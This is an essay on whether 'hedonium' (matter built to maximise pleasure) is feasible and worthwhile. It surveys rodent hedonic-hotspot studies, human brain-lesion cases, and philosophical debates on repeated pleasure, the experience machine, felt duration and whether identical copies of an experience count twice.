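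A mind full of craving would choose to stay as it is, so giving it a way out wouldn't show whether it was happy. Under some conditions, cocaine users will work for doses too weak for them to feel, and will choose them over salt water. The forum essay *Are wireheads happy?* concludes that someone who paid a surgeon to wire up their reward centre might end up no happier and desperate to keep the current on. A hedonist can reply that the surgeon should put the electrode where it would produce pleasure instead of craving.

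### How small the hotspots are

A hedonic hotspot is a small area where the right drug makes a rat like a sweet taste more. Researchers find hotspots by injecting tiny amounts of the drug at many points and counting how often the rat makes a pleased face. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, list five previously known hotspots. One is in the nucleus accumbens and one is in the ventral pallidum, both deep in the front of the brain. Two more are in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and one is in the brainstem. They add a sixth in the olfactory tubercle, which receives signals about smell.

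| Hotspot in the rat brain | Size | Effect of an opioid-like drug on liking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, upper front part of the medial shell | About 1 mm³ | Three times as many happy faces | Castro and colleagues |
| Ventral pallidum, rear half | About 0.8 mm³ | A robust increase | Castro and colleagues |
| Olfactory tubercle, front inner part | Boundaries not yet mapped | 1.7 times as many happy faces | Murata and Berridge |

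Kringelbach and Berridge estimate that a human hotspot takes up no more than a cubic centimetre. If one hotspot were enough for happiness, a builder could discard more than 99.9% of the brain.

The builder would have to copy exactly the right piece of tissue. An opioid-like drug makes rats eat two to eight times as much wherever it enters the medial shell of the accumbens, but it increases liking only in the hotspot and reduces it in part of the rear half. A builder who missed the hotspot by a millimetre or two might therefore copy tissue that increased wanting but reduced liking.

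The tissue must also be in the right state. Murata and Berridge tested the new hotspot in 13 rats, using three drugs and a harmless liquid on different days. They ran weak sugar water into each rat's mouth for a minute and counted happy faces in the video frame by frame. The opioid-like drug raised the number of happy faces to 173% of the usual level, and orexin, a substance the brain releases during hunger, raised it to 183%. Muscimol, which makes neurons less active, raised it the most, to 198%. A builder therefore can't assume that a hotspot produces the most pleasure when its neurons fire as fast as possible.

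Hotspots may also respond to unpleasant things. Damage to the rear of the ventral pallidum turns a rat's liking for sugar into disgust, and neurons there fire faster the more the rat likes a taste. But *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice* reports that bitter tastes activate the same area. The area contains several types of neuron, and researchers don't yet know exactly which ones produce liking.

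Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents, and much of it from Berridge's laboratory. *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, also places a hotspot at the front of the accumbens shell in mice, though feeding is a less direct sign of enjoyment than a facial reaction. In a human brain-imaging study, *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, activity in the pallidum tracked how much people liked things but not how much they wanted them. Kringelbach and Berridge also describe a patient whose ventral pallidum was damaged by a massive drug overdose. He said he felt hopeless and guilty and could no longer feel pleasure. This fits the rat findings, but the overdose could have harmed him in other ways.

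### Whether a hotspot is enough

*Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* describes a "bolt-on view" of pleasure, on which music, drink and sport all become pleasant when the same circuit is active alongside each experience. The rival "dissimilarity view" is that different pleasures share no such circuit. If the bolt-on view is right, someone building hedonium would need to understand only one circuit, but that circuit may do nothing without another experience to act on.

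Murata and Berridge's results in rats seem to support this suspicion. The drugs produced no happy faces before the rats received sugar water. Enhanced liking required both the drug and a taste. If hotspots only make other experiences more pleasant, a hotspot by itself would produce no pleasure, as one would expect if pleasantness is a tone that other experiences have.

However, licking is a reaction to food, so the test could miss the pleasure of a rat that felt wonderful for no reason and sat still. Rats come to prefer places where they have received some of these drugs, but a drug that doesn't increase liking can have the same effect. There may be no way to tell from a rat's behaviour whether it feels pleasure that isn't about anything.

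People have reported something closer to pleasure on its own. *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) reviews evidence that emotions arise below the cortex. Some patients whose seizures start in the hypothalamus burst out laughing, and a few say they feel genuine mirth. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, another deep structure, has had the same effect on some people with Parkinson's disease. Kringelbach and Berridge treated an amputee's phantom limb pain by stimulating his brainstem, and he reported deep pleasure as well as relief.

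These reports are direct evidence about felt experience, and they show that pleasure can occur without a joke or a taste to trigger it. They don't show that the stimulated region was happy by itself, because the rest of each patient's brain was still working. In the amputee, a small part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, became active at the same time. Activity there closely tracks how pleasant people say a taste is. The pleasure might have been in the brainstem, in the cortex or in the interaction between them.

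Intense pleasure may depend on several brain hotspots at once. Kringelbach and Berridge say that disabling any one of them weakens a drug-induced high, although ordinary enjoyment usually survives. Murata and Berridge tested whether the hotspots work as a network by measuring Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. After they stimulated the new hotspot, Fos increased in two of the others, but neither increase remained statistically significant after they corrected for checking 22 areas. Only an increase in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, remained significant. Their evidence for a single pleasure network is therefore suggestive at best.

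A builder working with simulations could record every signal that a hotspot received during someone's happiest moment, then play those signals to a copy of the hotspot without simulating the rest of the brain. The copy would go through the same activity as the original. If pleasure consists of that activity, the copy would be happy. If pleasure also depends on how the rest of the brain responds, the copy might not be happy, because nothing would receive its signals. No experiment has isolated a hotspot in this way, and the isolated tissue couldn't report what it felt.

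### Brains without a cortex

Rats with almost no cortex can still feed, groom, swim, fight and mate, though often at the wrong time or place, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. White describes an exercise in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for half an hour and say which rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old. Twelve chose the wrong animal, mostly because the rat without a cortex seemed livelier and more interested in the world. If all sixteen had guessed at random, at least twelve would be wrong about once in 26 attempts.

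White concludes that the cortex restrains emotion but doesn't create it. The hotspots are a problem for this view, since two of them are in the cortex and stimulating them increases a rat's liking of sugar. The students' mistake shows only that a rat without a cortex can behave eagerly, and eagerness is closer to wanting than to liking.

Even a happy face is uncertain evidence of enjoyment once enough of the brain is gone. Castro and colleagues report that rats still make the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from everything above it, although hunger no longer affects these reactions. This could mean that a brainstem can enjoy sugar, or that the rats make the face without enjoying the taste. In humans, facial expressions certainly don't always match feelings. White describes patients with brain damage who laugh uncontrollably while angry,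 and others who feel amused but can't produce a spontaneous smile.

The closest human cases are children with hydranencephaly, in whom fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* notes that the condition usually spares the brainstem, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the accumbens and the pallidum. Many of the places where rats have hotspots may therefore survive.

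The neuroscientist Björn Merker read more than 26,000 messages between the families of such children. In 2004 he spent a week with five of the families at Disney World and recorded four hours of video. In a passage quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Merker writes that the children were awake and responsive in ways a neurologist would normally count as conscious. They smile, laugh and cry. *When does consciousness arise?*, a 2026 paper arguing that feeling begins in the brainstem, adds that some recognise familiar people and have favourite music.

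These children are the best evidence that pleasure can survive the loss of most of a human brain. If they feel what they seem to feel, their case also counts against Armstrong's suggestion that hedonium might need more than a human-level mind. But scans can't rule out that some cortex remains, and none of the children can describe their experience.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that speech is the only reliable evidence of emotional feeling, and that animals and infants probably react without such feelings. Berridge calls this a double standard, because nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either. He also points out that a computer program could talk movingly about sunsets. Coppola takes a middle position in *What gives rise to human consciousness?* He thinks the oldest parts of the brain are enough for some basic forms of consciousness, while the newer parts expand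 and refine it. A hedonist might be content with a basic form if it could be as intense as any other.

### Cortex without the rest of the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting part or all of one cerebral hemisphere, an operation called hemispherotomy. The disconnected tissue stays in the skull with its blood supply intact, but it can no longer exchange signals with the body, the other hemisphere or the deep structures below. Some researchers have wondered whether it could be an "island of awareness", with dreamlike experiences it cannot express.

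In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain's electrical activity in ten awake children before and after the operation. Afterwards, the connected side of the brain still looked awake, but the isolated cortex produced the slow waves typical of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and still did so up to three years later. Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. In one large survey, people in the deepest stage of sleep were having no experience about 70% of the time, so slow waves don't rule out dreams.

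Brain scans, by contrast, seem to suggest that an isolated hemisphere could be conscious. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied 26 people after the same operation. The default-mode network is a set of brain areas that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. In the eight isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse, the network's main areas were still working together. Bauer and colleagues regard this as necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can also persist in comas and under anaesthesia, so the slow waves seem more informative.

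Both studies matter to anyone who wants to build hedonium from cortex alone, though neither tested for pleasure. Cortex seems to fall into something like sleep when it loses the signals that normally keep it awake. A builder would have to keep the deep structures that send these signals or imitate them.

### Removing one faculty at a time

**Memory.** Simple pleasure probably doesn't need long-term memory. Rats without a hippocampus can't learn new tasks but otherwise behave almost normally, and rats with only the brainstem still connected lick at sugar although they can't learn to dislike it. These findings are about behaviour, so they don't show whether the rats feel pleasure. Still, the taste of sugar isn't about the past, so it is hard to see why enjoying it would require memory. Enjoying a tune does require some, because a listener has to keep the last few notes in mind. The body also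 keeps traces of what it has recently consumed. When people drink chocolate milk, the pleasure-tracking part of the orbitofrontal cortex is most active at the first sip and shuts down once they have had enough. To make every repetition as good as the first sip, a builder of hedonium would have to erase those traces too.

A builder could omit the sense organs, since patients can feel mirth during a seizure without perceiving anything funny, and people can have pleasant dreams with their eyes closed. It is less clear whether the builder could omit all sensory experience, because no subject in these studies felt pleasure without experiencing anything else. Murata and Berridge's rats needed a taste before they showed any liking, and the laughing patients could presumably still see the room and feel their own laughter.

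**A sense of self.** *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* describes a man who had lost his entire insula, a part of the cortex that one theory treats as the basis of the feeling self. When an interviewer suggested that his mind belonged to somebody else, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place. His sense of self had clearly survived, which counts against that theory, but his case doesn't show whether pleasure can survive without a sense of self, which is what a builder needs to know. Newborn babies and children with hydranencephaly are better evidence, because they appear to enjoy things even though they probably have little idea of themselves as people. But again, the only evidence of their enjoyment is their behaviour.

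**Attention.** Like Sidgwick, Berridge thinks that attending to one's own pleasure can weaken it, so a builder might want to remove the mind's ability to check how happy it is. But removing all awareness of what is pleasant could leave the mind reacting to pleasant things without feeling pleasure. In one experiment, thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood didn't change. Angry faces had the opposite effect on their drinking. Berridge takes this as evidence that people can have emotional reactions they don't feel. The experiment measured how much people wanted the drink, so it doesn't show that they had unfelt pleasure.

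## Whether one perfect moment repeated is good

Suppose the builder has made a loop that is truly happy. Each pass lasts one second, and the machine will run for a billion years. It is still not obvious what the second pass adds to the first.

The argument for repeating a perfect moment is that if pleasure is good only because of how it feels, and the millionth repetition feels exactly like the first, then the two are equally good. Nelson (2020) examines an austere version of this view, basic prudential hedonism, on which all pleasure is good for the person who has it "without exception".

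Cases of forgetting make the argument more persuasive. If you had a wonderful afternoon by the sea and then learned that you'd had one just like it when you were three, it would be odd to conclude that today's afternoon did you no good. The point is even clearer with pain. If a surgeon operated on someone without an anaesthetic, erased the patient's memory of the operation and then repeated it exactly, few people would say that the second operation did no further harm.

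Many people still find the loop dismal. One defence is that it seems dull only from outside. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who says he is not a hedonist, thinks that the best possible pleasure would appear to whoever had it as "something of sublimity and energy and boundlessness", full of laughter and love. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* reports a similar defence of wireheading, which is that it disgusts us because the nearest things we have to it, such as drugs and pornography, are tawdry and shallow, and that a good version would not be.

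This is a fair answer to anyone who pictures hedonium as a rat pressing a lever. But it describes a single pass through the loop, and people who dislike the repetition can agree that one pass would be sublime. The builder also chose the sense of awe, and could have attached it to the sight of a blank wall. The awe is therefore evidence of how the loop feels, but not of whether repeating it is worthwhile.

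### Boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". He thinks losing this one value would make the future almost worthless, even if the experience was worth having once.

Boredom can mean an unpleasant feeling or a preference for new things. The feeling is no problem for hedonium, because a mind that remembers nothing can't get tired of anything. Yudkowsky objects that the repetition is bad even if nobody minds it.

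Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't object to all repetition. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he allows it in low-level processes, such as breathing, that support more interesting activities, and in very general ones, such as thinking, that leave room for endless variety. He wants novelty in the activities between these, where we can learn something. Playing one level of a video game forever would be boring even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Someone building a mind that repeats one perfect moment therefore couldn't satisfy him by changing a trivial detail each time. They also couldn't compare the moment to breathing, because repeating it doesn't support any other activity.

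Some of his readers doubted that everyone shares this value. One said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another said that some people can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still have fun. A third noted that interest recovers, so strawberries every six months may stay about as good as ever. But these examples still include some variety, since no two races are identical and the person eating strawberries has done other things since the last bowl.

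A stronger reply is that boredom is useful because it makes us explore. Suppose an agent's best known state is worth 10 per pass. An untried state will probably be worth 5, but has a one in a hundred chance of being worth 11. By trying it once, the agent loses 4.94 on average. If the new state is better, the agent gains 1 on every later pass, which makes the average gain 0.01 per remaining pass. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only if more than 494 passes remain. If the agent already has the best possible state, it has nothing to gain by exploring. On this view, boredom was useful for finding the perfect moment, and we no longer need it once we have found that moment.

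Yudkowsky agrees that evolution may have given us boredom to make us explore, and that most other optimisers would settle on the best option they had found. But he thinks that humans now value novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when using birth control. Pleasure also seems to have evolved because it leads animals to food and mates. If such an origin meant that novelty had no value in itself, pleasure would have none either, and there would be no reason to build hedonium.

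Some hedonists answer that pleasure is different because we are directly aware of its goodness whenever we feel it. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that we are directly aware of how pleasure feels. He replies that we learn from this only what the experience is like, and that calling it good is a further claim. If he is right, hedonists have to defend the value of pleasure much as Yudkowsky defends the value of novelty, by asking people what they care about on reflection.

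### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone in its tank could feel as if they were writing a great poem or loving and being loved, and would not remember having plugged in. Nozick thought we had reasons to refuse the machine, which we would not have if pleasure were all that mattered to us. He thought we want to do things and not just feel as if we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make.

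Someone might accept the experience machine but reject a loop of one perfect moment, or even the reverse, because the two have different faults. A life in the machine could be varied but would rest on false beliefs. If the loop contains only a feeling, its subject isn't mistaken about anything but doesn't do anything either.

Later experiments suggest that Nozick's case tests more than he meant it to. Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they would disconnect. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with only 13% of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and about half of those told that they were millionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that people refuse the machine largely because they are attached to the life they know. This can't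 be the whole explanation, because about half the people in two of his groups wanted to give up the only life they knew.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested whether the machinery put people off. In their experiments, 29% of people accepted the usual machine, 53% accepted a pill that gave the same sort of experiences, and 89% accepted a pill that improved their real abilities. Some of the resistance therefore seems to be to the machinery, but many people also want their abilities and achievements to be real.

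Kelly Inglis's version is the closest to hedonium. Everyone is connected to a machine that provides pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. This suggests that hedonium would be unpopular, but respondents may have been objecting to the loss of everything else in the world rather than to the state itself. None of these experiments isolates repetition. To do that, a researcher could offer people two equally pleasant lives in the machine, one varied and one repeating the same day without their noticing.

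Some of the horror may also come from imagining someone forcing people into the machine. Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who has put in writing that nobody may connect her to an experience machine. A well-meaning neighbour drugs her and connects her anyway. Carlsmith feels strongly that the neighbour has wronged her, whether or not her life now contains more pleasure. This counts against turning existing people into hedonium, but a builder who starts with spare matter doesn't override anyone's refusal.

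### Haydn and the oyster

A thought experiment in the philosopher Roger Crisp's 1997 book on John Stuart Mill tests more directly whether more of the same pleasure is always better. A soul waiting to be born can choose between two lives. It could be the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, is cheerful and successful, and dies at 77. Or it could be an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes.

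If value is the amount of pleasure, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's once it lasts long enough, though most people would still rather be Haydn. Even if each of Haydn's years contained a thousand times as much pleasure as one of the oyster's, the oyster would have had more in total after 77,000 years.

Mill could explain this by saying that some pleasures are so much better in kind that no amount of lower pleasure can make up for losing them. Hedonium might escape that objection, since its pleasure is as intense as the builder can make it. If the soul could choose between Haydn's life and the happiest second of that life repeated for a billion years, nobody could object that the second option contained only lower pleasures. Anyone who still chose the whole life would have to think that variety matters, or that something other than pleasure does.

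### A hedonist who rejects repetition

Hedonists don't usually think that variety matters in itself, but Bramble (2016) does in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. He holds that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing new into a person's life in the way it feels, doesn't make that life go any better.

Bramble's main example is Porky, a man invented by Feldman, who spends many years having sex with pigs. Porky enjoys it greatly and never feels pain, loneliness or boredom. Bramble thinks Porky's life is not very good, however long it lasts. He argues that this is partly because bodily pleasures are easy to notice but less pleasurable than they seem, while we tend to underestimate the pleasures of love, learning and art. But even weak pleasures would add up over a long enough life, so he also needs the claim about repetition. Porky's pleasures soon repeat earlier ones,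 while each friendship or great film brings a new pleasure.

Two everyday pleasures seem to contradict Bramble. Mary enjoys the same coffee every morning, and a man who passes a gardenia for the hundredth time breathes in and is glad to be alive. Bramble answers that such pleasures are often slightly new, because the drinker has a different conversation over the coffee or has learned to taste more in it. Even when they are the same, they can be useful because they relax us, keep us going and remind us that better things may be coming.

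Neither answer applies to the loop, because each pass is exactly like the last and no new pleasure is coming. The loop is therefore a better test of Bramble's claim than coffee is. He has to accept that after the first second, leaving the machine on is no better than turning it off.

According to the formula at the end of Bramble's paper, one person is better off than another in some respect if and only if she felt a kind of pleasure that the other did not feel, or felt less strongly, or the other felt a kind of pain that she did not feel, or felt less strongly. A loop that runs once and a loop that runs a billion times contain the same kind of pleasure at the same strength, so by this standard neither subject is better off. A builder who agreed with Bramble would try to give one mind as many different intense pleasures as possible, each once.

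Many hedonists would say that Bramble has given up hedonism, because he doesn't think a pleasure's value depends only on how pleasurable it is. He replies that a hedonist only has to accept the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm us without changing how our experience feels. His view meets this requirement, since two people who felt all the same things would still be equally well off. In a reply to the philosopher Ben Bradley, Bramble adds that a pleasure has no value except through its role in the whole life. So if the first pass of the loop had never happened, the second would have contributed just as much value.

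The formula treats repeated pains the same way, which makes it much harder to accept. If Ann has one second of agony followed by endless bliss, and Bob has one second of the same bliss followed by endless agony, both have felt the same kinds of pleasure and pain at the same strength, so by Bramble's formula neither is better off. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) makes this objection, arguing that on Bramble's view a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than one of eternal suffering. In an ordinary person, endless agony might bring new kinds of pain, such as exhaustion and despair. Dolorium running in a loop would bring none, so Bramble would have to say that a billion years of it were no worse for its subject than one second.

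He could avoid this by saying that repeated pains count and repeated pleasures don't. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* calls this asymmetry deeply implausible. It would mean, for example, that someone who had already felt every pleasure open to her but still got a headache once a year would be worse off for each extra year she lived, however much she enjoyed it. The asymmetry might still appeal to people who are terrified of dolorium but indifferent to hedonium.

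**A being that never remembers.** Bramble doesn't discuss memory loss, but his formula covers it, because it depends on whether a person has felt this kind of pleasure before, even if she doesn't remember it. If a woman with amnesia hears her favourite song every morning as if for the first time, only one of those mornings counts towards how good her life is. This is hard to believe, and it fits poorly with his reason for being a hedonist. He finds the experience requirement attractive because something that never "touches" a person can't help or harm her. Yet his formula implies that this morning's pleasure does the woman no good because of a pleasure she felt years ago, which has left no trace in her. Bramble also suggests, in what he admits is pure speculation, that we tire of things partly because we sense that they have few new pleasures left to offer. The woman doesn't sense this, so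 the suggestion doesn't support his view in her case.

If each pass of the loop is a separate being, Bramble's objection largely disappears. Every pleasure is then new to whoever has it, and a billion passes give a billion beings one new pleasure each. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the beings are separate. In a footnote, Bramble considers two people whose lives feel exactly the same from birth to death. He is tempted to think that they would be only one person, because there would be only one stream of experiences, though he admits that his intuitions are unclear. If he is right, duplicate passes would never add value, whether they ran one after another or at the same time.

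### One long life, many short ones or a single moment

Bramble's verdict therefore depends on how we describe the loop. If running continuously on the same machine is enough to keep the subject the same, a billion years of looping is one long life. If a subject has to carry something over from one moment to the next, such as memories or plans, the machine creates and ends a life every second. Total hedonistic utilitarians needn't choose between these descriptions, because they add up pleasure regardless of whose it is. But the choice matters to someone who thinks a life must contain a certain amount of good to be worth starting. They might welcome 80 years of bliss as a single life but reject it as about 2.5 billion one-second lives.

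The loop could also be a single moment that never feels as if it lasts any time. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2023) asks whether an experience's effect on our welfare depends on how long it lasts by the clock or how long it feels. He writes mainly about pain and only conjectures that his conclusions extend to pleasure.

Felt time can differ greatly from clock time. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took only a few seconds. One theory is that time drags when our thoughts speed up compared with the events around us. Mogensen accepts that this may explain such reports but denies that it makes pain worse, since it is hard to see why thoughts racing alongside a pain should make the pain matter more. On this theory, a hedonium loop with no thoughts and no view of the outside world would have nothing to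 compare, so its bliss would have no felt length. If only felt length counted, running the loop for longer could never make it better.

On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and felt time is the number of frames. A loop could then have a felt length even without thoughts. But Mogensen points out that a mind could have continuous experience with no frames. We would then have to say that a minute of its pain contained no particular number of experiences, or infinitely many, or exactly one. He thinks all three answers lead to absurd comparisons between minds. An unchanging bliss might well be continuous, and if it counted as exactly one experience however long it lasted, an eternity of it would be no better than one second of it.

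Another possibility is that our experience flickers on and off too quickly for us to notice, and that time seems slower when the flashes are closer together. An hour that seemed slower would then contain more pain or pleasure, but only because less of it was blank. The improvement would also have a limit. If each flash lasted 20 milliseconds and each gap 80, filling all the gaps could make an hour of bliss at most five times as good.

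Mogensen's most useful example for thinking about hedonium is a mind with almost no memory that is in constant pain for either one second or two. It is never aware of more than a few milliseconds at a time, and every moment of the longer pain is just like some moment of the shorter one, so the mind can't tell which it is having. Still, two seconds of pain seem worse than one. If the same is true of pleasure, an unchanging state of bliss gets better the longer it lasts, even though its subject never notices that it is lasting.

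Many people have the opposite intuition about a computer simulation run at different speeds. Mogensen imagines that probes record all the brain activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, a computer replays it, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. Each replay feels the same to its subject, which suggests that speed makes no difference to how good the life is.

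Mogensen isn't convinced, because saying that a fast and a slow life feel the same requires matching up their moments, and someone who matches them by felt time has already assumed that felt time is what matters. The fact that both replays carry out the same computation doesn't settle the question either. An abstract description of a computation leaves out how long each step takes, which may be important because conscious experience happens in time.

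One computer might run the one-second loop a million times a second while another runs it once a second. After an hour, the faster computer has produced a million times as much good if felt time matters, but if clock time matters, each has produced one hour of bliss and the extra speed adds no value. Mogensen finds clock time more plausible than it first seems, but he also takes seriously the possibility that neither measure matters in itself. He admits that the intuition in favour of felt time is hard to give up.

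| How we describe the loop | If clock time counts | If felt time counts | On Bramble's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long life | Better the longer the machine runs | Better the more passes it completes | No better than one pass |
| Many short lives | The total grows with the running time | The total grows with the number of lives | Each life gets the full value of one pass, unless identical lives are one life |
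| One moment with no felt length | Better the longer the machine runs | Never better than a moment | No better than one pass |

### If pleasure is not the only thing that matters

Some desire theorists, who judge a life by whether its subject gets what it wants, would value the loop almost as highly as a hedonist does. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes Preference-Hedonism, a theory much like Heathwood's, on which a pleasure is greater the more we want it while having it. If the subject wants its state just as much on every pass, every pass is equally pleasant.

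Desire theorists disagree about how the duration of a desire matters. According to Mogensen, Dale Dorsey holds that a long-held desire matters more because it affects a person's welfare at more times. Heathwood thinks that only the time we spend both wanting something and having it counts, not the time we spend wanting it beforehand. A mind that always wants its present bliss both wants and has it for as long as the machine runs, so Heathwood's view gives a reason to run the machine longer.

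Other desire theorists give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. Phoebe wants to understand real physics and live with her real family, so by this standard replacing her life with the loop would be a disaster for her. A mind built for the loop doesn't think about its life as a whole, so it can't want that life to contain anything else. If only desires about one's whole life count, the loop is neither good nor bad for this mind. If its desire for the present moment also counts, the builder can easily make a perfectly satisfied being by leaving out every desire that would be hard to fulfil.

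Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so the loop has some value on this view, but it contains none of the other goods. A common objection is that nothing can be good for someone who would never find it at all appealing. The mind in the loop will never miss having friends, and it seems strange to pity it for lacking them. Bramble, though a hedonist, rejects the principle behind this objection. He describes Testy Tom, a grumpy old man in 1964 who is horrified to find himself enjoying the Beatles, and argues that the pleasure is good for Tom although he doesn't want it.

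On an objective-list theory, the loop's value depends on how the goods combine. If we add them, a loop that scores 1,000 for pleasure and 0 for everything else still gets 1,000, and enough passes will make up for everything it lacks. If we multiply them, the zeros make the loop worthless, however much pleasure it contains. Yudkowsky's view is closer to multiplication. He thinks that losing any one of several values could leave the future with nothing worth having, so a universe of real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them might also be worthless.

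A builder might try to raise the other scores by choosing a moment in which someone understands a beautiful proof. The mind would then have some real knowledge each time, but repeating the moment wouldn't add to it, because understanding the same proof a million times doesn't give a person a million pieces of knowledge. Bramble believes that pleasure works the same way, while most hedonists think a repeated pleasure is just as good the second time, as a repeated pain is just as bad.

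## Counting the happiness: copies, units and energy

The enormous totals of happiness claimed for hedonium come mainly from running many copies of a happy state at once, rather than repeating it over time. Suppose a trillion computers all run the same blissful second simultaneously. On one view, the universe contains a trillion moments of bliss, while on another it contains only one, so the builder could switch off all but one of the computers without losing any happiness.

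A builder who knew the number of moments would still need to know how much pleasure each one contains and how much energy it takes to produce. The pleasure would also have to come in units that the builder could add up and compare with units of pain.

### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, named the two views. Duplication is the thesis that two identical brains in identical states have two distinct but identical streams of experience. Unification is the thesis that they have only one stream, which both brains produce. Neither thesis is about personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one experience. A total hedonistic utilitarian only needs to know how many experiences there are.

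Bostrom argues that the choice between Duplication and Unification is more than verbal, using the example of someone deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Duplication is true, making the copy creates a second experience of agony, which is a strong reason not to do it. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain and a hedonist has no objection. Everyone agrees that there would be two lumps of matter with the same pattern, but choosing a definition could not settle whether to make the copy. Bostrom thinks it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere, so he accepts Duplication.

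He also points out that the universe is quite likely infinite. If it is, chance will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that we can't cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience we might cause exists anyway. Hedonium would be pointless if the builder wanted to reproduce the happiest possible human state, because even the first copy would add no happiness.

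Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine evidence from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers measure 3.1 through error or deception, but we can trust our reading because far more observers get the right figure than the wrong one. If identical experiences merge, however, there are about as many distinct experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, so our own reading is almost no evidence of the true temperature. A defender of Unification could try to count the number of brains as evidence without letting it increase the amount of experience. Bostrom expects any such change to be less natural than accepting Duplication.

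His appeal to intuition is weaker. He says that if Unification were true, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later. But a supporter of Unification can reply that both brains produce the same experience, much as two pages can contain the same sentence. Each brain would then keep producing experience, including the pain of a pinprick.

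### Zuboff's novel

In *One Self*, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines a scientist who puts your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other, and gives both the same stimulation. The scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the brain activity doesn't change, and then swaps the other quarters one by one. After each swap, you clearly seem to be where you were before. But by the end, all your original matter is at the other end of the table. If the scientist had picked up the two whole brains and exchanged them, we would have said that you had moved, although the result would be the same. Zuboff doesn't believe that the way the brains were exchanged could alone determine where you are. He concludes that there was only ever one experience, which occurred at both ends of the table.

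He compares an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains one novel and one Huck, and if someone burns a copy, Huck survives in the other. On this view, a builder who makes a trillion copies of a blissful state is like a publisher who prints a trillion copies of one book. Extra copies of a book at least let more people read it, but extra copies of the blissful state would not have even that use, because hedonium has no readers.

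Bostrom replies that the swapping story does not undermine Duplication, because at every stage there is one experience at each end of the table. There are two experiences whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged all their matter. This seems right, since the puzzle is about which brain is yours, and a hedonist can count the pleasures without solving it.

Zuboff also has a statistical argument. Your existence was extremely unlikely if it required particular atoms to come together in a particular way, but unsurprising if any atoms in any arrangement would have done. Someone who finds a thousand coins lying heads up should suspect that they are double-headed, and Zuboff thinks you should likewise conclude that every conscious being is you. Even if he is right about who has the experiences, that leaves open how many there are, since one person who was everybody could still have a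 trillion pleasures at once.

### A computer cut down the middle

If copying a mind creates a second experience, that experience should begin at some point. Bostrom looks for that point by imagining a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires, and someone turning that computer into two.

1. Electrical signals pass along each wire.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the middle of each wire. No current crosses it.
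3. They slip a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. They pull the two halves of the computer apart.

Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Imagining a plane has no effect on the computer, and by the fourth step the two halves already work separately. Before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. Afterwards, each half of the computer would carry on by itself even if the two received different inputs.

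By this test, a billion identical minds that shared all their machinery would be one mind, because nothing would separate them.

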